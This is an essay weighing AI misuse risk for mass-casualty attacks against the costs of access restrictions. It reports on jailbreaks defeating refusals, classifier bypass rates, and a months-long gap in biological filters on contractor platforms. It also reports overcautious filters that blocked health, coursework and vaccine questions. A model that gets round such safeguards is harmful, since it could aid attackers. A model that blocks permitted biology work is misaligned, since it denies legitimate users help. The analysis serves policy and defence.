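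Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would use a technology of mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it. Their motives might be ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. How much damage they do depends on how easy the technology is to use and how destructive it is. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb. But if the same effort could produce something that killed billions, one success would be enough to destroy civilisation, and Bostrom expects that this would happen within a few years. Anthropic similarly prioritises biological threats that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm is substantial even if few people try.

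Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, whereas in the formula above, halving q halves the expected number of attacks. The results differ because Bostrom is estimating the risk to civilisation's survival. If 8,000 people could each destroy a city, stopping 4,000 of them would save civilisation only if the number of attackers needed to devastate it lies between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom treats this number as equally likely to fall within any of several orders of magnitude. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the range spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving would prevent devastation 5% to 10% of the time.

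Partial measures are most useful while attacks are rare, because stopping half of them prevents half the harm. Once an attack is so easy that hundreds are on the way, stopping half changes little, and only near-total prevention would be enough. Evidence from laboratories and real plots suggests that the most destructive attacks are still rare, which is a reason to value imperfect safeguards now but not to expect them to work forever.

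### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are finding it easier to do great damage with guns, germs, computers or other technologies, though many people in technology say they are. Binder's counts show that unconventional plots have become rarer since about 2000, which supports Hanson. Bostrom could answer that a black ball would arrive suddenly, without a prior trend. That is true, but it also means that the lack of a trend could never be strong evidence against his hypothesis.

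Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. A society that designs its rules around the worst thing anyone can imagine may accept surveillance it would otherwise reject. Bostrom concedes that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of intensive policing and that a full judgement would have to consider them.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's framework but criticises two of its assumptions. He argues that each invention depends on earlier ones rather than being a random draw from an urn, so researchers could map where dangerous technologies probably lie and avoid them. Such a map would be an information hazard of the kind Bostrom described, and Ćirković doesn't explain who should be allowed to see it. He also argues that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, isn't a fixed group.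 People join it because of their experiences, and he suspects that many do so because of totalitarian regimes and ideologies, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to control. His main illustration is a character in a novel, which is weak evidence, but the general point is sound that if the group's size can change, a policy can increase it.

An AI servant also differs from easy nukes in that it makes only the information tasks easy. An attacker still needs the materials, practical skill and nerve, whereas in the thought experiment anyone who wants to cause an explosion can. The present situation looks more like a stage Bostrom describes, when a new and dangerous technology still takes special equipment and training. Only a small, identifiable group can use it then, so screening that group can noticeably lower the risk and leave time to prepare more lasting protection.

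### When an unrestricted copy appears

In the invented example, restricted access kept the expected number of attacks at about 0.002 a year. Suppose another developer releases an open-weight model as capable as the restricted one, and one million of the 100 million users download it. If would-be attackers were no more likely than other users to download it, the release would add only about 0.0002 attacks a year.

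People planning mass harm would probably be keener than most to get an unsupervised copy, because it is more useful to them than to a student doing homework. If a tenth of them got it and could run it, the total expected harm would be 0.0038. If half did, it would be 0.011, and if all did, 0.02, the same as if the developer had never restricted anything. The danger therefore depends on how many of these few people find the copy and manage to use it, and the number of downloads is a poor measure of that.

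The older restriction would still have reduced the expected number of attacks by 0.018 for each year before the copy appeared. Its value depends on how long that gap lasts, which is an empirical question about how AI capability spreads.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this. They write the performance p of a trained model as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing power:

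p = f(i)

Training AI models becomes more efficient every year, because chips deliver more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

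Both effects come from the same improvement, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while everyone else reaches the level they used to be at. A dangerous ability would usually appear first in the models of a few rich companies, then in those of smaller firms, and eventually within reach of individuals, by which time the rich companies would have something better. The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Once a program reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, more money hardly improves it, so everyone else catches up.

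Leading AI developers' advantage doesn't automatically protect anyone, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the planned attack. The access effect determines when that model becomes available, and the performance effect determines how capable defenders' models are by then.

Individuals can catch up sooner than the model alone suggests, because most people don't train the AI they use. If they had to, and a system cost $1 billion to train, it would take six years for the price to reach $1,000 if it fell tenfold every year. Instead, they rent access, which lets the developer supervise them, or download an open-weight model, which lets them skip the training cost. Pilz and colleagues note that releasing a model's parameters is irreversible, and theft could have the same result.

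### Prices

The cost of using AI is falling even faster than the cost of training it did in that example. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts this at six times the pace for computing power and 54 times the pace for electricity in the century up to 1973.

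The price of a given level of performance can fall much faster than average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example from Epoch's research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do roughly as well for $0.0004. That is about 725 times cheaper in under 18 months, compared with 47 times at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the rate ranged from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

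These price falls make little difference to the patient individual in the thought experiment, because even a thousand questions at the old price would have cost $300, much less than the equipment. They matter more to someone who wants agents to work for weeks without a break. They also allow companies to give away abilities that they recently charged for, which increases N.

A hostile user would choose an open-weight model for its lack of supervision and would not mind paying a bit more, so price cuts on leading models do little to reduce the risk of misuse. Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because leading models are also getting cheaper for the same performance, which is reasonable as an argument about business.

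### How far behind open-weight models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The difference in ability is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly from around three months in October 2025.

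The lag between open-weight models and the frontier varies with the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026. It gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a harmless skill that resembles guiding someone through manual work. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute puts the cyber lag at four to seven months.

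The measured lag of open models also varies with the test. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer figure is probably more accurate for practical work, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

None of these figures is for biology, where the lag matters most. Anthropic first switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. That model scores about 143 on Epoch's index of general ability, and an open-weight model released two months later scores about 146. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and a general index may miss a difference in biological knowledge. Still, the safeguards may have kept that level of general ability away from unsupervised users for only a couple of months.

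Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at its CB-1 threshold in June 2026. If open-weight models lag in biology by the same four to ten months as they do in general, an open-weight equivalent should arrive between October 2026 and April 2027.

The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, which adds a further delay. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A person could rent the hardware instead, but that would again involve a company.

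Open models' lag of a few months protects people only from attacks that need the newest models. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that open models are already good enough for many violent purposes, since terrorists accept far lower precision than armies do. He acknowledges a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, but his argument fits the finding that chatbots produced workable plans for conventional attacks. Holding back the strongest model may prevent almost no attacks at the lower end of mass harm, where attackers have managed without AI.

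With the invented numbers, a restriction that lasts four to ten months prevents between 0.006 and 0.015 expected attacks. The developer can restrict each later model too, so that would-be attackers always have an AI that is some months old, but the AI available to them still improves over time. Restriction therefore postpones each increase in risk, and the value of the delay depends on what other people do in the meantime.

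### Whether defenders can use the head start

Pilz and colleagues hope that the companies with the strongest models will use their lead for defence. In computer security, they can do this directly by using a strong model to search for software flaws and help repair them before weaker models can find them. Unlike access limits, these repairs lower s for everyone, including people with an unrestricted copy.

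Security fixes take longer to deliver than to find. Epoch AI's page lists an October 2026 study in which an open-weight model examined security fixes for a popular web browser that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In such a case, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and their head start is the time between the fix's publication and its installation.

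Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model finds a serious flaw in software used by 1,000 hospitals on the day the model is released, and that each month a fifth of the hospitals still exposed install the repair. If an open-weight model of the same strength appears after four months, 410 hospitals are still exposed, compared with 107 if it appears after ten. The longer delay protects many more hospitals, but an attacker can still do harm by finding a single exposed one.

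The prospects for defence are worse in biology. Pilz and colleagues think biology may strongly favour attackers, because even a much better model may fail to find a cure for something a weaker one helped to create. Anthropic says it prioritises biological and chemical weapons partly because robust defences are harder to build against them than in computer security. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, and a lead of four to ten months is a short time to do that.

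Governments can make general preparations without knowing the threat in advance. Earlier detection of outbreaks, larger stocks of protective equipment and more hospital capacity all reduce the deaths from an average attack. Halving those deaths would halve the expected harm, regardless of who had access to which AI. Governments can start this work before a dangerous model exists. On present evidence, the head start seems useful in computer security if companies and their customers act quickly, but much too short by itself in biology.

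### Published estimates

A few researchers have tried to quantify the risk. In the best-known study, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in a given year. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies then adopted precautions including safeguards on closed models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

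An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since every such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. The specialists also thought precautions could remove most of the increase, as vetted access did in the invented example. But those precautions included controls on materials, so the estimate doesn't show that limiting access to AI would be enough.

These estimates are opinions, and similar experts have both underestimated how fast models would improve and overestimated how much they would help beginners. Most of those in the study expected AI to reach the specified level only after 2030, but tests showed that o3 had reached it by April 2025. In the survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, forecasters expected far more novices to succeed with AI than did. Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate in the same way, because even if it were exactly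 right, the event would occur about once in 67 years.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute), starts from the test results instead. Anthropic cites it for the view that AI could materially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks, and adds that assessment methods are still very uncertain.

Risk estimates based on test results are uncertain, partly because a trial covers only some stages of a project and the chance of success depends on all of them. Expected deaths also depend on how many people would attempt an attack and how many each attack would kill, which the trial doesn't measure.

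In February 2026, Anthropic judged its models' contribution to this kind of catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible", without giving a number. The company thereby avoided claiming knowledge it doesn't have, but readers may interpret the phrase very differently. One may take it to mean a chance of one in a thousand a year, and another one in a million. For an attack that could kill a million people, those readings differ by 999 expected deaths a year.

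### Multiplying guesses

Critics of such calculations object, with good reason, that multiplying several guesses produces a number that looks scientific but means very little. In the invented example, if the stronger AI is generally released and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the best guess is 20 expected deaths a year. Suppose the true values of q, s and H could each be up to ten times higher or lower. If all three errors went the same way, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Independent errors would partly cancel, but under standard assumptions the 95% range would still run from about 0.4 to 1,100 deaths a year.

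The best guess of 20 deaths a year is also lower than the average over all the possibilities. If it is ten times too high, the true figure is 18 deaths lower, but if it is ten times too low, the true figure is 180 higher. Under the same assumptions, the average is nearly 160 deaths a year, eight times the product of the three best guesses. People who enter their most likely value for each term will therefore tend to understate the expected harm. How much they understate it depends on how likely the extreme values are, and nobody has data on that.

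Giving a wide range can't protect an estimate from a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Bostrom recalls that American scientists calculated the yield of a 1954 nuclear test as six megatons, with a range of four to eight. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because an ingredient they had expected to add nothing added more than the one they had counted. Citing Ord and colleagues, he makes the same point about tiny probabilities. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is flawed and the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

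The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to support a policy. Suppose that releasing the stronger AI to everyone would save 50 lives a year through faster medical research. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, restricting the AI saves lives overall only if at least one user in 18 million would attempt an attack each year. That rate is far higher than the historical record suggests and far lower than Bostrom's one in a million, so reasonable people could disagree about the restriction.

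If an attack would kill a million people, the threshold drops to one user in 18 billion, and restriction looks right under almost any estimate of how many users would attempt one. Hanson's warning about extreme cases applies here, because anyone can justify a restriction by imagining enough victims. The result assumes that the AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% even for an attack on that scale. If it raised the chance by only one in a million, the threshold would rise to one user in two million. For the largest attacks, the case for restriction depends mainly on how much an AI raises the chance of success, which trials so far have measured only for harmless tasks and older models.

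## Ways of limiting access and what each costs

Developers and governments can limit what a hostile user gets from a model at many points between its training and an attack. The table lists the main measures roughly in the order they act. The last column shows what protection each measure still provides after someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

| Measure | Who loses what | After an equal open-weight release |
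|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Every user loses that knowledge | Helps only if the open model's developer did the same |
| Guarding or withholding the trained parameters | Outsiders can't run the model themselves | No effect |
| Trained refusals | Users lose answers to openly harmful requests | Weak, because the person running the model can alter it |
| Filters on questions and answers | Users without an exemption lose whole subjects | Absent |
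| Monitoring of accounts | Suspicious users lose the service | Absent |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Unchecked users lose the strongest abilities | Absent |
| Reports to the police | Users who reveal violent plans lose their secrecy | Only people around the user can report |
| Screening of gene-synthesis orders | Customers lose anonymous access to some products | Unaffected |

### Removing knowledge and guarding the model

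If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model can reveal much less, however a user asks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. These models had much less knowledge of those threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards for open-weight models had withstood. But these models were small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

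Anthropic also removed some training data from its models, and reported in February 2026 that this had somewhat reduced their abilities in biology. It thought a sophisticated attacker who obtained the trained parameters could plausibly undo the removal. Removing data limits every user, including vetted scientists, because a developer can't give them access to knowledge the model doesn't have. The developer could train a second model for scientists, but would then have to guard that model.

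Removing data from a model's training set works better if the data are also hard to get elsewhere. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for handling certain biological data the way sensitive health records are handled. Some developers had already left data on viruses out of training, but other people could add them later through further training. Controls would make that harder, but scientists would have to apply for data they can now download, and nobody can recall data already on the web.

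A company has to keep a trained model's parameters from being stolen, since a thief could run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic believes its security would stop most attackers, except sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. That is probably enough against the lone individual in the thought experiment, but it is less reassuring if a state steals a model and the copy spreads.

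A rival can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. The imitation may have some of the original's dangerous abilities but none of its safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists preventing distillation as one reason users can't see more of a model's reasoning. Legitimate users therefore lose a way to check the model's answers.

The strictest option is to withhold a model altogether. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic has an internal model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5 and no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so this isn't clear evidence of restraint. OpenAI's delay of its Astra model was more directly about misuse, because the company couldn't rule out that Astra had critical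 abilities in cyberattacks. Astra has since been released, so the delay was useful only if defenders used the extra time.

### Refusals and filters

Trained refusals cost little and probably deter people who act on impulse or give up easily, but they are poor at stopping someone patient. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that widely known techniques could overcome the refusals of most AI models that lacked additional filters. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes similar failures that experts hired by the companies had documented.

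A filter is a separate program that checks the user's questions and the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can improve it without retraining the model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the filtered one. The filter increased the computing needed by almost 24% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. These extra refusals would fall mostly on people who ask about biology and chemistry, so a biologist could be refused much more often than the average suggests.

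Anthropic worries most about methods that defeat a filter across a whole subject without making the answers worse. It pays outside testers up to $45,000 for finding a new one, and an average of more than 100 testers a month have taken part since May 2025. As of February 2026, it knew of no publicly available method that had worked since May 2025. Testers had found some privately, and although most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse, Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

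The lack of known public failures is encouraging, although people who find a weakness may keep it to themselves. Thezvi infers from the August 2026 report that the British government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new weaknesses than Anthropic's other sources. If so, the number of known weaknesses depends heavily on who looks for them, and a company without such a tester could also have no known public failures despite having a worse filter.

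A filter that usually works is a serious obstacle to a long project but a minor one to someone with a single question, provided the company closes each gap quickly. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective public methods of bypassing its filters to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At one day in ten, someone who needed help on 30 separate days would wait about 300 days on average, while someone who needed a single session would wait about ten.

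This evidence concerns chemical and biological weapons, the subjects that Anthropic's strictest filters cover. GAO got plans for conventional attacks from four chatbots, but that is evidence about weaker safeguards. Extending the strict filters to every kind of violence would affect far more people, including novelists, historians, police officers and frightened teenagers.

### Eleven months without the filters

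A filter can also fail because someone forgets to turn it on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological filters had not covered the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released a model with these filters, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

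The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the affected conversations never reached the people or programs that review suspicious traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers that its CB-1 threshold describes.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to test dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 transcripts chosen at random from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clear misuse.

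The gap therefore probably didn't help anyone prepare an attack. A rough calculation supports this. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given an easy means, which is Bostrom's high figure, a random group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one. The contractors weren't necessarily a random group, though. Anthropic concedes that a hostile person could probably have got hired by one of the vendors, but they would have had to know about the gap to seek the job because of it.

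Anthropic's other reassurance, that most of the conversations were short, deserves less weight than the review. People averaged 2,660 exchanges each, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations.

The incident matters most because it suggests that other safeguards may have similar gaps. Anthropic had built a strong filter, paid people to attack it and published a favourable risk assessment while the gap was still open. None of that work revealed the gap, because the assessment didn't cover the contractor platforms. The company now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Thezvi agrees, and suspects that people who get past a filter may often have found somewhere it doesn't run.

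A smaller failure on the same platforms supports this suspicion. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models at the time, without the biological filters. Anthropic responded impressively fast, closing off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its response depended on the outside tip.

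According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show that its safeguards are worse. An outside audit would show more than voluntary disclosure can. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request one of these reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

### What filters cost patients and biologists

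When its filters flag a request as dual-use, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes it to Opus 5, a weaker model, instead of refusing it. The user still gets help, but loses the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic said in August 2026 that this difference was too large for Fable 5 to be usable yet for professional biology research or drug development. The restricted subjects included virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are also central to making vaccines and medicines.

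At launch, the filters affected far more than professional research. The blogger cremieux complained in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that they blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic then retrained them to separate everyday questions from sensitive research. Forkast reports that this cut diversions of harmless biology questions to the weaker model by roughly 85%, which suggests that much of the original blocking did not improve safety. The 85% figure doesn't measure the remaining burden on researchers, since the restricted subjects stayed restricted.

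A disease outbreak makes the problem more urgent, because a filter can react to a subject just when many people have a good reason to ask about it. In May 2026, during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, the pseudonymous forum user pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude had flagged questions about a vaccine as a security risk. The post quotes a message offering to continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model. One person replied that public-health researchers openly discuss vaccine design methods in their papers. This is one user's anecdote, and it doesn't establish that the filter delayed anyone fighting the outbreak.

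Another user describes a similar experience in *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* and asks whether a model could infer that a user has good intentions. Often it can't, because a vaccine designer and an attacker may ask identical questions, and a model that accepted a good explanation would also accept a well-written lie. Better filters can avoid flagging blood-test results as weapons research, but distinguishing between users who make the same request requires information about who is asking.

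Concern about legitimate research is also why Anthropic has not always extended its filters as far as it could. In February it had aimed them at known weapons, and it warned that covering every use that might help someone design new ones could seriously slow beneficial research. Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making the risk of new weapons very low would be worth the harm to society. That harm is hard to measure, because if refusals delay a medicine by a year, no record shows that they caused the delay.

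### Watching the whole account

Monitoring whole accounts can reveal a project made up of harmless-looking questions. It also makes filters more useful. If a filter lets through 4.4% of harmful requests at random, someone who needs 30 answers would make about 680 attempts, and anyone who looked at the account would notice the roughly 650 that were blocked.

Monitoring is difficult because almost all users are innocent. In the earlier invented example, two of 100 million users attempt an attack in a given year. Suppose a monitoring program flags both of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 innocent users. Staff would then have to review 10,002 accounts to find those two. At half an hour per account, this would take about 5,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly three people. A large company can afford that, but the reviewers would have to stay alert through thousands of false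 alarms and read many private conversations.

In May 2025, Anthropic planned to run more powerful classifiers on conversations after they had taken place, to find attempts to defeat its filters. By February 2026 it had given this less priority because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. It expected its broad filters to catch people who pursued a weapon by asking about apparently harmless topics. But a filter broad enough to cover every such topic would also block a lot of legitimate science.

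According to its September 2026 threat report, the company still investigates accounts and shares information with the authorities where it considers this appropriate. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the users in all five of the report's biological cases had hidden their countries. Monitoring can pick up this useful warning sign, which a single question would not reveal. But a scientist might also hide their location because the service isn't available where they live, so hiding it doesn't establish an intent to harm.

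### Checking who the user is

Vetted access is meant to supply the missing information about the user. Anthropic exempts some people from its biological filters after manually reviewing their needs. In February 2026, one major life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Government employees with the right security clearance could also use Claude without the filters on isolated networks, and there was no fixed limit on how many could do so.

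Anthropic used to exempt whole organisations, but since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals who can show they need them. An exemption for a whole company also covers employees who don't need it, such as accountants, and anyone who steals an employee's login. Anthropic still reviews each organisation's security, and it now also assesses whether the organisation's work could itself substantially increase the risk of harm. It considers misuse of an exemption unlikely but not implausible, and expects to grant more exemptions.

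Vetting favors large companies, which have lawyers, security staff and a contract with the developer. A student, a small laboratory or a university in a poor country may do equally valuable work but have no one to apply on their behalf. Exemptions also create a security risk, since an outsider might try to take over the account of any of the 10,000 people who hold one.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, it announced a special-access programme that gave vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model. In February 2026 it added a computer security scheme that let individuals use more sensitive abilities after verifying their identity and gave selected professionals further access. Identity checks can reach more people than manual review but provide less information about each of them. That trade-off seems right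 for computer security, where there are many defenders and they need the same tools as attackers.

Google's arrangements in 2025 were more varied. It offered research organisations its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, through a trusted-tester programme meant as much to improve the product as to prevent misuse. It also let academics apply for a copy of the trained parameters of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. A scientist who has the parameters has more freedom than one who is exempted from a filter, but Google can't watch how they use the model or take it back. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models on their own computers and can end a user's access in minutes.

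Checking a user's identity reveals little about their intentions, but it removes anonymity, which may deter someone who fears arrest, and it makes it harder for a banned user to return. The drawback is a record linking people's names to their questions. For people in authoritarian countries, or with an embarrassing illness, that record could be more dangerous than anything the check prevents.

### When to tell the police

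A ban closes one account but leaves the person free to go elsewhere. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker about eight months before the killings but had not told the police. Its rule was to report only an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and it had judged that the conversations didn't meet this standard. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), another machine-written summary, also describes OpenAI suspending accounts without informing the authorities.

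A lower threshold would catch more real threats, but also many more people who aren't dangerous. If staff in the invented example correctly dismissed 99% of the 10,000 innocent users, they would still report 100 of them for every two real attackers. The police could probably investigate 102 people a year. But a report might lead to an armed visit to the home of a novelist or a teenager in distress. Other users might stop confiding their violent thoughts, including people whom an assistant could have persuaded to seek help.

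The word "imminent" suits a threat of violence tomorrow better than a year-long project, because a patient planner might not seem to meet that standard until it was too late. For mass harm, a sensible standard would give more weight to the severity of the plan and to signs of continued preparation. A company could also ask an outside specialist to review a case before giving the police a user's name.

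### Controls outside AI

Premise 5 depends on barriers that no chatbot controls, and governments can strengthen them. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can check each sequence against lists of dangerous ones and ask who the customer is. Screening delays honest laboratories when it flags their orders, but it also denies attackers a service that would otherwise do a difficult piece of work for them. It works equally well whether the attacker used a supervised AI, an open-weight model or a library.

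The main weakness of DNA screening is coverage. Many companies screen voluntarily, but a determined customer needs only one that doesn't, so a supplier that screens carefully may lose the order without preventing the harm. A legal requirement to screen would address this much better than stricter checks by companies that already do. In 2024 the US government introduced rules for buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Gounder (2026) still listed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research this September in *Anthropic report*.

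Screening software can also miss things. Microsoft researchers found such a weakness, told suppliers privately and helped them fix most of it before publishing their results in 2025. This is a good model for handling an information hazard because defenders got the details first. It also worked because there were few suppliers to tell.

Compulsory screening would still work after the release of an equally capable open-weight model, unlike the AI safeguards that the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists considered alongside it. That is a strong reason to introduce screening first.

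### Structured access, buffers and resilience

Most of these measures require the developer to keep control of the model. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use AI systems through controlled, arm's-length interactions, usually over the internet, and prevent them from modifying the systems to escape the controls. This gives developers an option between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. They can give a schoolchild, a doctor and a virologist access to different capabilities, and change those permissions if they discover a mistake.

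The August disclosure counts against this view but doesn't refute it. Structured access lets one company correct an error for every user at once, but it also means one wrong setting can remove a safeguard for 50,000 people. Shevlane could reply that Anthropic was able to restore the safeguard because it still controlled the model, and that it could not have done so after an open-weight release.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell write that restricting an ability usually reduces its good uses along with its bad ones. They consider restrictions warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be targeted fairly narrowly.

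By these standards, the case for restriction is stronger for severe biological harm than for conventional violence. Information on conventional attacks is easy to find elsewhere, and the police have experience preventing them, so an AI company that blocked every related question would inconvenience many people for a small gain. Biological weapons could do enormous harm, and the other defences against them are weak. The restriction may still be too broad. Fable 5's launch filters plainly were, while the revised ones, combined with exemptions for scientists, come closer to being narrow enough.

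Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the falling cost of AI makes it impractical to keep a given ability out of most people's hands for long. She recommends concentrating on the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first appearance of an ability in a leading model and its wide availability. Society can watch the leading models and use this period to prepare.

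In Toner's argument, restricted access still has a use, but its main purpose is to provide a buffer, the time people have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. A company that immediately releases such an ability to everyone without safeguards leaves hardly any buffer. Filters, vetting and securing the model's parameters preserve it, and vetted access also lets the people who have to prepare use the ability. Open-weight models lag behind the leading models by four to ten months on most tests, and that lag is an estimate of how long the buffer lasts.

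Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) points out that a model often lacks the context needed to recognise misuse. A fraudulent email can look exactly like an ordinary business message, and the harm lies in a link or attachment that the model never sees. An email provider is better placed to catch it. They extend the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which warns that attempts to stop the spread of AI can create single points of failure and recommends making society more resilient.

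The problem of composition is a strong argument for resilience measures, because a DNA supplier, a shopkeeper or a neighbour might notice a project that looks harmless to an AI company. Resilience also protects against natural epidemics and attackers who use no AI, so the money isn't wasted if the fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. AI can itself help with resilience. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes its growing use in disease surveillance.

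But email is a favourable example, because a spam filter handles millions of attempts, can be improved after its errors, and is still useful if it misses some. A defence against a pandemic may go untested until it is needed, and one failure could kill millions. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore strong for fraud and most cyberattacks, but weaker for the rare cases that most easily meet Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for a restriction.

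Resilience also depends on institutions that may not be ready. Experts complained that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was absent during the May hantavirus outbreak (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). A neglected public-health agency takes years to rebuild, whereas a company can tighten a filter in a day. In the November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their case for spending more on resilience is convincing, but this neglect is also a reason to keep the upstream restrictions until that spending has had an effect.

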